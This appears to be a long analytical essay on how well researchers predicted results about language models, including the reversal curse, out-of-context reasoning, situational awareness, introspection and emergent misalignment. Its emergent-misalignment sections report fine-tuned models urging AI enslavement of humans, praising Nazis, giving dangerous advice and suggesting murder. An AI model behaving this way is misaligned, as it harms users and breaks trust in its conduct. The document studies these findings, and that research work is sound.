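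The forecasters were right, but most of them had not mentioned that the reversal must preserve the order of words within a chunk. Golovneva and colleagues found this in tests with artificial symbols and with biographies. For example, "Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*" reversed word by word becomes "Time Through Journey A directed Barrington Daphne". A model can learn from this to produce "Barrington Daphne" after "Time Through Journey A", but users will ask about *A Journey Through Time*. If the names stay intact, the reversed sentence begins with the film's title as users would write it. Max H's proposal to reverse text word by word was therefore probably too simple, and the hedge that a more sophisticated process might be needed was sensible.

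This condition also shows that the forecast could have been wrong. Even if training on reversed text adds the answer to the data, the model still had to use what it learned from unnatural, backwards sentences to answer an ordinary question, and whether it could do so depended on the details.

Gwern also predicted that no fix for the reversal curse would bring large gains on benchmarks that weren't designed to test it. Golovneva and colleagues report that reverse-trained models did better than standard models trained on the same data when data was the limiting factor, but not when computing power was. Gwern gave no threshold for "large", so it is impossible to settle whether this gain qualifies.

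In the clearest test of the BERT forecast, *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (April 2026), Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry trained models on invented facts. They stated most of the facts in both directions so that the models could learn that the relations are reversible. They held back the reverse direction of some facts and tested the models only on those reversals. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy was close to zero on every dataset.

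They then tried two kinds of training with blanks. A bidirectional model filled in missing words using the text on both sides. A left-to-right model received a copy of each sentence with blanks in it, followed by the full sentence, so it sometimes had to produce the first name after the second had already appeared. They used small models trained from scratch for the simplest of their four datasets. For the other three, the bidirectional model was BERT-Large and the left-to-right model was Gemma-3 4B, which Google released in 2025. The table leaves out one dataset, a hierarchy of invented categories, because the test in the last column was not well defined for it.

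| Invented facts | Bidirectional model | Left-to-right model with blanked copies | When the name to be recalled was never blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple symbolic relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The celebrities come from the original reversal study, in which GPT-3-175B scored about zero. BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, is roughly 500 times smaller. BERT-Large and Gemma differ in size and in their original training, so the gap between them doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the training method. The co-author's forecast was mostly right, but the 60.2% score on the nonsense words shows that some of the problem remained.

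The results in the last column test the co-author's reason as well as the forecast. Accuracy fell to 0%, even for bidirectional models, when Coda-Forno and colleagues never required the models to predict the name that the reversed question asks for, so seeing the words on both sides of a gap is not enough to answer that question. On the simplest dataset, the bidirectional model succeeded reliably only when they blanked both names at different times. The co-author had written something very close to this about "_ is B" and "A is _" two and a half years earlier.

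### The reversal curse in 2025 and 2026

Models trained in the ordinary way still show the reversal curse. In the simplest dataset of the 2026 study, the model saw 99% of the facts in both directions and still failed on the 1% it had seen in only one. This test was much more generous than the 2023 experiments, so it is unlikely that the original models failed simply for lack of examples of reversal.

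More data has not solved the problem either. The co-author argued in 2023 that the reversal curse matters little in practice, because many facts appear in both orders. Golovneva and colleagues replied, in effect, that word frequencies are extremely uneven, so even a training set of trillions of tokens contains many facts too rare to appear in both orders.

Developers don't seem to have widely adopted training on reversed text. *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that publicly available models could not understand reversed input, while models trained from scratch on text in both directions understood both equally well. The public models should have done better if they had been trained on large amounts of reversed text. Researchers were still proposing remedies for left-to-right models in 2026, as in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity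 Bridge* (2026).

Gemma-3 4B is small by 2026 standards, so its failure on newly learned facts doesn't show how often users of the largest models encounter the problem. A model that can write out its reasoning may also avoid it. Max H found in 2023 that GPT-4 usually named Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son if the prompt told it to list celebrities and their mothers first, and predicted that a more capable model could learn to do this without the hint. That would help users, but the failure of out-of-context reasoning would remain, because the model would be writing the fact into its context in the forward direction and then reading the answer from it.

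Researchers have become more careful about what counts as a failure. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), which studies models that generate text by filling in masked words, points out that "B is A" is not always a valid inversion of "A is B". It defines the task by a relation and its proper inverse, such as "is the mother of" and "is the child of". This answers Dweomite's objection about red apples, so anyone making a forecast about reversal now has to name the relation.

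### Explaining a result and predicting a change

Plausible explanations of a known result are easy to find, and they may not agree. The blog post *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* (18 October 2023) is by another reader who had not been very surprised. It also describes memory as a lookup, but emphasizes how often each name appears in training data. Tom Cruise appears often, so a model benefits from storing facts under his name, whereas Mary Lee Pfeiffer appears so seldom that storing facts under hers would waste capacity.

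Both this explanation and Nanda's would lead us to expect GPT-4's failure on the Tom Cruise's mother example, but they predict different results for invented facts in which the name and the description are equally common. A model should do about equally well in both directions if rarity is the whole cause, but fail on the reverse if direction is the cause. The 2023 experiments with invented composers and directors had already shown failure on the reverse, so a reader who relied on rarity alone in August would have been wrong about the paper's main experiment.

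Two commenters made opposite predictions about the reversal curse in people before anyone knew the answer. The commenter jefftk predicted that humans would also find "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" harder than the forward question, because they file the information under the celebrity. Caspar Oesterheld predicted the opposite, because people recognize many names that they could not produce. Both arguments are sensible, and if a study had already found either result, one of them would have made it seem obvious.

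The forecasts about reversed text avoided this problem, but they were easy. Nearly everyone who replied expected the same result, so their success is little evidence of who forecasts better. Everyone who gave it a 95% chance, for example, would have the same Brier score of 0.0025. Their success does suggest that researchers could predict the effect of a specific change to training once they knew about the failure and had discussed its cause. To predict the failure itself, someone would have had to think of the question first.

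Part of Nanda's argument went beyond the known result. He wrote that a lookup from B to A "would be a separate entry", which implies that even a model that could answer in both directions would store the fact twice. No one had tested this in 2023. Coda-Forno and colleagues later tested it by comparing the internal states that produced each answer in models that had learned to reverse. Averaged over 20 facts, the state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse. A linear classifier also found no distinctive step from a fact to its reverse. In the left-to-right model, that step resembled a step to an unrelated fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues interpret these results as showing two separate entries, but allow that a nonlinear link could exist.

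## Asking colleagues in advance: an informal poll and a blind survey

When researchers poll colleagues before publishing, they choose the question, and their colleagues answer without knowing the result. Evans and his co-authors did this at least twice. In 2024 Evans described an informal poll about the latent-inference experiments in *Connecting the Dots*. His team later ran a survey about emergent misalignment that hid the real results among other possible ones.

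### The latent-inference experiments

Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five tasks with different kinds of hidden fact. In one, the function task, a model sees single input-output pairs and then has to state the rule.

In the city task, the researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos names such as "City 50337" and trained models to predict the distance and direction from these cities to known ones. They left out known cities within 2,000 km so that a model couldn't work out the answer from a nearby city, and added noise to the distances so that it couldn't match them to figures it had memorized. In the coin task, a model was trained on single tosses and had to state the coin's bias. In the parity task, each variable was 0 or 1, and each document showed only whether the sum of several variables was odd or even.

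The mixture task lacked the labels, such as "City 50337", to which a model could attach what it learned in the other tasks. The team picked two functions out of five, say x − 1 and 3x. Each document showed three input-output pairs from one of the two, without naming the function or mentioning that there were two. The model then had to pick both functions from a list.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
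| City locations | Named the right city 56% of the time | Did better |
| Functions | Defined most of the simple functions, struggled with more complex ones | Not run, because of the cost |
| Biased coins | For 22 of 24 models, their probabilities revealed whether they had trained on a 70% or an 80% coin | The same for 8 of 8 models |
| Mixture of functions | Poor, but above the baseline | Did better |
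| Parity | Gave the right value 80% probability on average (guessing would give 50%) | Did better |

The coin result is weaker than it looks in the table. Models trained on the 80% coin gave the answer "0.8" a consistently higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin, but the models were not accurate when asked for the bias. The city result is stronger because GPT-3.5 could also use what it had inferred. When the team asked what people eat in City 50337 and offered foods from neighbouring countries as alternatives, the model gave the right food an average probability of 57%.

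Someone who heard about these experiments beforehand would have had decent reasons to expect failure. GPT-3.5 did worse on every task when the evidence was in its prompt than when it was fine-tuned on it. With up to 200 training documents in the prompt and no written working allowed, it essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. Anyone who had tested GPT-3.5 that way would probably have decided that the problems were too hard for it. The comparison favours fine-tuning, since the team chose the tasks to suit it and used up to 32,000 relevant documents, but a forecaster couldn't have known how much the extra documents would help.

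After fine-tuning to produce f(x) from x, GPT-3.5 could also work out x from f(x). The 2023 paper on the reversal curse might well have led readers to predict failure here too. The team suggest that the curse doesn't apply because the functions are simple rules, not arbitrary links between new names, and because the model already knew how to invert a function. Both reasons are plausible, but the paper gives them to explain a result the team already had.

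### The 2024 poll

In the August 2024 interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans said that most of the results had surprised him. He said he "did informally poll various alignment researchers before", asking whether they thought this would work, and that "for most of the results in the paper, they said no". He did not say exactly what he asked, when he asked it, or whether the experiments had already finished. He also did not say who or how many people he polled, how many said yes, how strong their doubts were, or which results "most" covers.

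Neither the main text of the paper nor the team's forum post mentions a poll. The acknowledgements list 14 people thanked for discussions and feedback. They may include some of the people Evans asked, but the acknowledgements do not mention predictions.

Which results the colleagues got wrong matters a great deal, because the models did much better on some tasks than on others. A colleague who predicted that models couldn't identify a mixture of functions was nearly right, but one who predicted that they couldn't name a hidden city was wrong.

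The phrase "most of the results" also doesn't fit well with a single question about whether models can do this kind of reasoning. Evans may have described several experiments separately. If so, the team may already have run some of them, which would make the poll a small blind survey. Or he may have asked the general question and later treated a general "no" as a prediction about each result. In that case, his colleagues were judging latent inference in general, while the team had picked particular tasks.

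In the forum post for *Connecting the Dots*, the team say they chose problems partly "based on the intuition that OOCR [out-of-context reasoning] could work for them". They add that they didn't have to try many and that basically all of them worked, though they had to adjust the difficulty of the tasks and the tests. A colleague could reasonably have expected models to miss most hidden facts someone might think up, but to have a fair chance on five tasks selected and tuned by people who wanted them to work.

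The same passage seems to conflict with Evans's own surprise at most of the results, since the team thought the tasks could work. But "could work" may have meant something like a 40% chance. Five independent tasks with a 40% chance each would all succeed only about 1% of the time, so a researcher who thought each one worth trying could still be astonished when they all did. The tasks are not independent, since one underlying ability might produce all five successes, and that makes it more likely that all five would succeed. But a researcher who hadn't thought about this connection would have been surprised anyway.

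Evans described another surprise in the same interview. His team had asked the base version of GPT-4, which had not been trained to act as an assistant, to describe itself and its situation. He had expected it to answer as a person would, for example as a programmer called Bob in Chicago, and to score zero. It discussed AI in 15 of 20 answers. As with the latent-inference results, he described his surprise after the experiment, but this time he also said what he had expected.

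The poll shows that at least some people who followed alignment research closely expected models to fail on at least some tasks, but not whether that was the usual view. Evans himself wanted stronger evidence.

### Predictions in the forum thread

One commenter on the forum post for *Connecting the Dots* objected that fine-tuning may only attach a new name to a known function, a point Evans's interviewer later raised. After working out this explanation, the commenter concluded, "I now think your results are unsurprising". Another, writing after emergent misalignment had become better known than latent inference, also found the result natural on reflection but added, "I would not have predicted this".

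Evans replied to the first reader that the models were much more reliable at predicting outputs than at stating the rule. This is a problem for the explanation, because if fine-tuning simply connects f to an existing concept of "x − 176" that the model can already describe, a model that computes f well should usually be able to state what f is.

A reader in the thread asked whether a model that states the wrong rule also makes the matching mistakes when it computes outputs. Before testing this, a member of the team guessed that models better at computing outputs outside the training range would also tend to be better at giving definitions, and that a model's outputs would fit its own stated rule no better than the true one.

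Across models and functions, the correlation between how well a model computed a function and how well it could define it was about 0.16. This is in the predicted direction, but so weak that the first ability barely predicts the second. The second guess was tested on a single function, 1.75x. The model scored 82% on inputs outside the training range, while its definitions included 2x, 2.8x and 3.5x. Its outputs fitted these definitions much worse than they fitted the true function, as the team member had expected.

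These are small predictions about a side question, and the team member already knew the data fairly well. But the guess, the test and the result all appear in the same public thread, so readers can compare the prediction with the result, which they can't do for the poll.

### Evans's forecasts about larger models

The team had only two models to compare, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave both models. They had chosen the training settings using only GPT-3.5, so Evans thought the comparison probably understated GPT-4's advantage. They wrote in the forum post that out-of-context reasoning would "likely improve with model size". Evans was more doubtful in the interview when asked about a future GPT-5: "I'd guess future models might not be much better at this specific task."

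Both statements could be true, because a general ability can improve while performance on one artificial task barely changes. The second is very hard to prove wrong, because it contains "guess" and "might" and he didn't say what "much better" would mean. Someone could have scored a forecast that GPT-5 would name the hidden city less than 70% of the time after the same fine-tuning.

The indirect evidence is mixed, and the later studies discussed here cannot settle the question because they extended the work instead of repeating the original tasks on newer models. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), for instance, treats the inference of hidden values as an established ability and studies a different one, using facts from earlier training to make sense of later examples.

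In the 2026 80,000 Hours interview, Evans himself gave some of the evidence against his guess when he said that models are "rapidly improving" in the reasoning they can do without writing it down. The question about food in City 50337 needs this kind of reasoning, because the model must first work out the country and then recall what people eat there. Balesni, Korbak and Evans note in *Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning* that earlier work had found that models struggle with such two-step questions, and that attempts to measure the ability had produced mixed evidence. A newer model that is better at combining two facts should do better on the food question, even if it is no better at identifying the city.

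The same interview covers an experiment that resembles the city task. Evans's team assembled 90 facts that together matched Hitler's biography. Each fact was innocent on its own and, as with City 50337, no single document was enough to reveal the identity. The interviewer called the result concerning and introduced it as an example of models generalizing in ways that are hard to predict. The result suggests that the ability extends well beyond distances on a map, although it doesn't show how a newer model would score on the city task.

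*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) found the opposite trend. The researchers further trained existing models on invented facts and measured how far the models extended those facts to related members of a taxonomy. With the amount of new data held fixed, larger models generalized less. The researchers suggest that larger models memorize the new facts faster and therefore generalize more slowly. This fits Evans's doubt, but the largest model tested had 7 billion parameters, and the trend may not hold for the larger models he was talking about.

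His guess now looks too cautious for the strongest models, mainly because they have become much better at reasoning without written steps. But someone could cite *Latent Taxonomies* to argue that this kind of learning is different, and only rerunning the experiment would settle the question.

Evans made one numerical forecast in the 2024 interview, about his team's benchmark of situational awareness. The best model then scored 54, and a realistic maximum was around 90. The best score had been rising by about 10 points a year, so he estimated that models would reach the maximum in roughly three years, though he said it could be sooner or later. At exactly 10 points a year it would take 3.6 years, until early 2028, so the forecast isn't due yet.

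### A survey that hid the result

The second, more careful attempt concerned emergent misalignment, which Evans's team had discovered by accident. According to a comment by Jan Betley, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment*, the team had trained models to write insecure code for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own behaviour. When asked whether they were aligned with human values, these models gave themselves low scores, so the team checked whether the scores were accurate.

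In the training data for *Emergent Misalignment*, a user who seems to be a novice asks for some simple Python code, and the answer contains an undisclosed security flaw. After fine-tuning on such examples, GPT-4o sometimes responded to neutral questions unrelated to code by writing that AIs should enslave humans, giving dangerous advice or expressing admiration for Nazis. Evans described the controls in his April 2025 talk. The misalignment disappeared when the code was secure. It also basically disappeared when the code was just as insecure but the user had asked for insecure code and given a reason, such as a computer security class.

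The team surveyed researchers before releasing the paper in February 2025. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Evans explained that respondents "had to look at a long list of possible experimental results" and judge how surprising each would be. The list mixed the real results with other plausible experiments and outcomes. Respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

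Evans described the survey a little differently in 2026. He told 80,000 Hours that the team had run "a little survey" asking people whether they could predict the result, without telling them that the result already existed. Evans said people did not expect it. Predicting a result is a different task from rating how surprising a given result would be, because respondents have to come up with the answer or at least choose it. The 2025 description is probably more accurate, since it is more detailed and was given much closer to the event.

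Accounts of the survey also describe the respondents differently. Evans called them "researchers" in 2025 and "people" in 2026, while *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study by a different team, calls them experts. Together, these accounts give the survey's design and the overall direction of its results, but none gives the number of respondents, the recruitment method, the list of outcomes or the average ratings. Readers therefore can't tell how large the difference was or how many people disagreed.

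### What hiding the result gains

Hiding the result guards against hindsight bias. Someone who already knows that the model praised Hitler will look for reasons why it would, but a respondent who sees that outcome in a long list has no reason to explain it more than any other.

The other outcomes on the list are decoys, included so that respondents can't tell which one prompted the survey. If the survey asked only whether training on insecure code makes a model praise Hitler, respondents could easily guess that it does.

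Decoys also provide a baseline for the ratings. Suppose respondents rate the real results 8 out of 10 for surprise on average. If they also rate the decoys 8, they may find any specific claim about a strange experiment surprising, and we learn little from the rating. If the decoys average 4, respondents were expecting something other than the real results, and the list may show what they expected. The announcement says that respondents found the real results highly surprising, but doesn't compare them with the decoys.

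The surveyors still choose the decoys, and their choice can produce almost any contrast. Praise for Hitler would stand out among dull alternatives, such as slightly worse code or shorter answers, but not among a dozen equally shocking ones.

A specific outcome is also less likely than the general one it belongs to. A respondent might think there is a 30% chance that the model will turn bad in some broad way, and picture ten equally likely, mutually exclusive ways for this to happen. Each would then have a 3% chance, so the respondent would rate every one as very surprising. These ratings would overstate how much emergent misalignment in general would surprise them. Hitler and anti-human statements may have stood out partly because they are so specific.

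Even so, the team could use the survey to answer readers who said the result was obvious. When a reader called Will wrote that broader misalignment seemed a fairly straightforward consequence of the training, Evans replied that researchers who didn't know the results had not expected them. Will accepted this and said, "I find myself disagreeing with those researchers." His reply was fair, because a survey can show that a group didn't expect something, but not what any particular person outside the group would have said. Mowshowitz went too far in writing that most of those who said they had expected the result were misreporting what they had thought beforehand and that "we can prove it".

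Some of the other reactions Mowshowitz collected are more useful because they include what the commenter expected instead. Teortaxes would by default have expected a general loss of ability and some hacking tendencies confined to code. Colin Fraser said he had predicted the result and was still surprised. According to Mowshowitz, Fraser had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. This was correct, but many other results would also have fit the prediction because it didn't specify which preferences would change or how.

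Evans also pointed out in the thread that the main result was only one of several findings, and that a good theory should explain most of them. This is probably the best argument for surveying people about a whole list of results. Someone who reasons that bad training data makes a bad model would predict the main result, but might also predict misalignment when the user in the training data asks for insecure code for a class, since the code is equally bad. That second prediction would be mostly wrong. A respondent who predicted the whole pattern would have shown some understanding of the cause, while a correct answer to a single question could be a lucky guess.

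### Preregistered questions are not predictions

As another precaution, the original study's team preregistered 48 test questions, which *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (2026) later reused. This fixed the questions in advance but didn't record how the team expected the model to answer, so it wasn't a prediction, though readers can easily mistake it for one.

It prevents researchers from choosing questions after seeing which ones make the model look bad. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers 5.7% of the time across 48 questions, and all the misaligned answers come from the same eight questions. A researcher who reported only those eight would get a rate of 34%.

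A commenter under the forum version of *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* argued that something like this had happened. The original paper's first plot used eight questions, and the commenter objected that the team hadn't shared how they chose them. By the commenter's account, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to these questions 20% of the time, but to the preregistered questions only 5.7% of the time. The commenter considered the lower rate indistinguishable from the 5.2% for a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 4–5% on both sets. The commenter concluded that the original study had shown only weak misalignment outside the domain of the training data.

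This conflicts with the impression Evans gave in his talk, where he said that only the insecure-code model showed more than trivial misalignment on the eight questions. He also said that the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests and behaved quite differently from the model trained to comply on other benchmarks. How much the two models differ therefore depends on the test.

The dispute also affects the survey, because it makes it unclear which result people had failed to predict. On the commenter's figures, the forecast "at least 10% of GPT-4o's answers will be misaligned" is correct for the eight questions but not for the preregistered ones. A sceptic who had predicted a small effect, no bigger than that of training a model to comply with harmful requests, would look right only on the preregistered questions.

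The commenter granted that 5% might still be surprising, given how little the test questions have in common with insecure code. The follow-up team had found much higher rates after fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice about extreme sports. Those models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent. The commenter replied that this was a shorter jump, because advice is much closer to the test questions than code is. One of the researchers answered that going from a wrong vitamin recommendation to suggesting that a user murder her husband is a significant jump across domains, and that the disagreement was about what "broad" means. Neither persuaded the other, and they could not settle the disagreement because nobody had defined "broad" before the experiments.

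The follow-up team counted an answer as misaligned if GPT-4o, acting as judge, scored it below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Later studies give more reasons to be careful with this measurement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and that models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* argues that the usual evaluation overestimates the effect.

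*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment but found it highly sensitive to minor features of the training data. At first, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely an effect of response length in the data. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. A forecast of whether the misalignment would be easy to reverse could therefore have been right or wrong depending on response length, which nobody would have thought to specify in advance.

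A useful forecast of emergent misalignment would therefore have to specify the training data, the questions, the judge and the threshold, and give a probability. The preregistered questions meet one of these requirements. The survey listed outcomes, but it is unclear from accounts of it whether the list specified how often a behaviour had to occur.

### Asking again after publication

After the paper came out, nobody could repeat the survey with respondents who had never heard of emergent misalignment. Researchers could still ask for predictions about experiments that nobody had run, and some people volunteered them.

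Janus, a commenter quoted by Mowshowitz, expected a stronger model of the same type to show a stronger effect and a weaker one to show less. Two months later, Evans reported that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers substantially more often than GPT-4o. Janus had said they hadn't read the paper, although its abstract mentioned that the effect varied between models. The evidence from smaller models is weaker. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* tested nine models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found only a weak tendency for misalignment to increase with size. Google's Gemma models were harder to misalign than the others.

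Fraser suggested that insecure code might teach GPT-4o to do the opposite of its earlier safety training. He proposed testing a base model, which has had no such training and so should not show the effect if he was right. Mowshowitz asked Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, which gave an 85% chance that the effect would appear in a base model.

Evans reported in his April talk that the result depended on the format of the questions. Base models replied to ordinary questions with code, but when the team put the same questions in the format of the coding prompts, base models were even more misaligned than models trained as assistants. Claude's forecast has a Brier score of 0.02 if the result in the coding format counts as success, and 0.72 if the model had to answer ordinary questions. The first reading is more natural, because ordinary questions don't fairly test a model that only replies with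 code, and on that reading the result counts against Fraser's explanation. However, Claude didn't specify in its forecast which format would count.

Evans did not report a new survey for these results. He said the team "didn't know how this was going to" work in the experiments with reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering. The forum version of *Model Organisms* also reports no new survey and cites the earlier one.

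*Numberwang*, a related project, takes a more open approach. It describes a pilot experiment on whether language models can do scientific research and asks readers to predict the outcome of the larger experiment before it takes place. Since there is no result to hide yet, the researchers don't need decoys, and respondents can't infer anything from being asked. But respondents choose themselves, so their predictions may not represent the field. The experiment also tests how models reason in general, not what they learn from fine-tuning.

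At the end of his April 2025 talk, Evans asked whether researchers could predict behaviours like emergent misalignment instead of discovering them by accident. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. They found this statistical relationship in experiments they had already run. To make a forecast, someone would have to apply it to a new model and publish the expected scores before fine-tuning begins.

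## What the self-awareness studies record about expectations

The models in the latent-inference experiments worked out facts about cities, coins and functions. Evans also co-wrote three studies of what models know about themselves, published between mid-2024 and January 2025. The best evidence of what the researchers expected comes from an interview and a comment thread, where they sometimes said how surprised they had been and what they had expected instead.

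### The Situational Awareness Dataset

Laine and colleagues built the Situational Awareness Dataset (2024) to measure how much a model knows about itself and its surroundings, and whether it can act on that knowledge. Evans said in *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that the dataset had 17 tasks and about 12,000 questions, and that the team tested 19 models. Some questions are simple, such as when the model was released. In other tasks, the model has to tell its own writing from a person's, or recognize whether a prompt comes from pretraining, fine-tuning or a test of its abilities.

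One task gives different instructions to humans and AIs, such as telling AIs to answer in German. A model has to apply the fact that it is an AI to follow the right instruction. Evans called this "surprisingly difficult" for many models.

In some of the more unusual tasks, a model that imitates its training data will fail. In one, the model must pick two random words and give one a 70% chance of being its next word and the other a 30% chance. A transcript of another model doing this correctly would show only one word, and that word would vary between transcripts. The design therefore implies that a model imitating such transcripts will fail by spreading its probability over many words. The models did tend to spread their probability more widely than the instructions allowed.

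On a handful of tasks, models did little better than chance. Base models generally did much worse than models trained as assistants.

Evans was more surprised by some results than others. When asked to describe itself and its situation at length, Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, guessed that it might be part of a study of self-awareness in language models, though the prompt hadn't mentioned one. Evans was only "moderately surprised", because he had already seen this model give insightful answers and score well on the benchmark. A viral post had also shown the model noticing that a question was probably a test. His expectations had evidently risen during the project, so we can't infer from the remark what he would have predicted at the start.

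The base version of GPT-4 surprised the team more. It discussed AI in its long answers, where Evans had expected it to score zero, and it beat chance on quite a few tasks. He said he had expected little because, as far as he could guess, the model's training text, which ran to 2021, contained very few conversations between people and AIs.

Evans wrongly predicted that the base model would score zero on the long answers. His best guess afterwards was that the questions resembled ones people put to AIs, and that the model was continuing the kind of text in which such questions appear. He thought this was more likely than the model having any deeper knowledge of being an AI, so he may still have been right that the base model has little situational awareness.

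The interviewer suggested that people could have predicted this, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on a version of GPT-4, had talked about itself in early 2023. Evans replied that Bing had been fine-tuned and almost certainly had a prompt describing its situation, so its behavior was poor evidence about a base model.

He also generally expected models to score higher when they could write out their reasoning, though he didn't say by how much. At that point, the team had let only two of the 19 models write out their reasoning.

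### Comparing a model's self-predictions with another model's

A model can answer many questions about itself from its training data, for example if a developer has included its release date. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, wanted to rule this out. They defined introspection as acquiring knowledge that comes from a model's internal states and that the training data neither contains nor implies. To test for it, they compared two models:

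1. They asked one model, M1, ordinary questions and recorded its answers. Asked for the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji", M1 might say "Honduras".
2. They fine-tuned M1 to predict some property of its answers. If someone had asked M1 for the next country, what would the second letter of its response have been? Here the right answer is "o".
3. They fine-tuned a second model, M2, on the same facts about M1.
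4. They asked both models about M1's behaviour on kinds of task that had not appeared in the fine-tuning data.

M1 and M2 have the same evidence about M1's past answers, so if M1 still predicts its own behaviour better, it is probably using something M2 doesn't have. The questions ask about a property of the answer because a model could otherwise just answer the original question. To identify the property, the model has to work out what it would have said and then reason about that, without writing anything down.

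M1 did predict its own behaviour better than M2 did, and the result held when the models swapped roles. Giving M2 more data about M1 didn't close the gap, because M2's accuracy levelled off. When the team fine-tuned M1 further to change its behaviour, its self-predictions changed to match.

The self-predictions also reflected answers that M1 was unlikely to give. Binder, the paper's first author, illustrated this with made-up numbers. If a model would answer "dog" 60% of the time, "cat" 30% and "fox" 10%, then when asked for the second letter of its answer, it should answer "o" 70% of the time and "a" 30%, because "dog" and "fox" share a second letter. The models came fairly close to this pattern, although their fine-tuning data had included only the most likely answer.

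The advantage was far from universal. In the comments on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, the forum version of the paper, the team described several conditions in which it was small or absent:

| Model and condition | Did the model predict itself better than another model did? |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning | No, Llama 70B predicted it better |
| GPT-4 without fine-tuning | Only slightly |
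| GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning | The team found no introspection |
| GPT-4o and Llama 70B after fine-tuning, simple tasks | Yes |
| More complex tasks | The team found no introspection |

GPT-3.5 could repeat its own earlier answers fairly well, but struggled to work out a property of them.

Researchers dispute whether the successful cases show introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that M1 and M2 may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily, so M2 might predict M1 badly even if M1 has no special access to itself. The comparison is most convincing when the two models are nearly alike, which GPT-4o and Llama 70B are not.

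Binder and colleagues have also narrowed their claim. In the 2024 abstract, they ask whether language models can introspect. In the abstract of the 2025 conference version, they acknowledge that human introspection covers a broad range of abilities and say that they study "a specific capability". Researchers still disagreed about the broader question in 2026, when *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cited work with titles as different as *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* and *Can LLMs introspect? A reality check*.

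### Readers who found the self-prediction result obvious

The forum thread under *Looking Inward* resembles the one about the reversal curse. One reader wrote that it "seems obvious" that a model would predict its own outputs better than a separate model would. The reader compared this to fitting a linear and a logistic model to each half of a dataset, and argued that nobody would call linear regression introspective just because the two linear models resemble each other more than either resembles a logistic one.

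Evans replied that the result wasn't obvious, and that it was easy to run experiments in which models show no advantage in predicting themselves. This is a good answer because the reader's argument doesn't mention fine-tuning. If that argument were correct as stated, GPT-3.5 should have predicted itself better than Llama 70B did even before fine-tuning.

The reader then suggested that fine-tuning might teach a model to treat the hypothetical question as a rephrasing of the original. Thane, another commenter, developed this into a sceptical account of the whole study, in which a fine-tuned model learns to ignore "if you were asked" and works out the second letter of the next country. In this account, M1 beats M2 because M1 is more likely to give M1's answer to a slightly reworded question.

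The team partly agreed. They had suggested in the paper that models might simulate their own answer and then reason about it, which is close to what Thane described. What remained was mostly a disagreement about whether to call this introspection. Two people could therefore have predicted the same numbers and disagreed about whether "models can introspect" had come true. (The team's own example in the thread gave "o" as the third letter of "Honduras", and a reader cited the slip as evidence that people are unreliable at this kind of question too.)

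Another commenter had the opposite complaint and called the success rate "incredibly low". This commenter argued that a model with real access to itself should quickly discover, without training, that it can run the question and report the result, and should then score very highly. Binder answered that fine-tuning may bring out an ability the model already has, and that OpenAI's models don't always give the same answer to the same question, which limits how well their answers can be predicted.

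One reader thought some advantage was inevitable, while another thought genuine introspection would have produced a much larger one. Both were reacting to the published result, and neither had said beforehand how large an advantage would count for or against introspection.

One co-author wrote in the thread, "I actually find our results surprising", and doubted that anyone would have thought it obvious that such simple fine-tuning would produce all three main results. The co-author added that the team would have found nothing that looked introspective a year earlier, because they had failed with GPT-3.5. A prediction of failure made in 2023 would therefore have needed revising by the time of the paper.

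The team had asked M2 what "you" would have said, although the correct answer was what M1 would have said. A reader in the thread thought this might have confused M2. Binder said the team had assumed the wording wouldn't matter after enough fine-tuning examples, but hadn't tested this. If the assumption is wrong, part of M1's advantage comes from the wording.

Binder also mentioned that the team had started asking models for their second most likely answer but stopped before it had data to report. The team presumably had an expectation about that experiment too.

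### Describing a behaviour learned from examples

In *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), Betley and colleagues studied behavioural self-awareness. They trained models to behave in certain ways, such as making risky decisions or writing insecure code, and then asked the models to describe themselves. Binder, describing work that was not his own, wrote that models could describe the trained behaviour in several domains.

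In a simplified version of the experiment, each fine-tuning document offers a choice between a certain payment and a gamble, such as $50 for certain or a 10% chance of $500. The amounts and odds vary, but the answer is always the gamble. Because the two options are worth the same on average, this consistent preference suggests a taste for risk. No document uses the word "risk" or describes the person choosing. After fine-tuning, the researcher starts a new conversation that contains no gambles and asks the model how it feels about risk.

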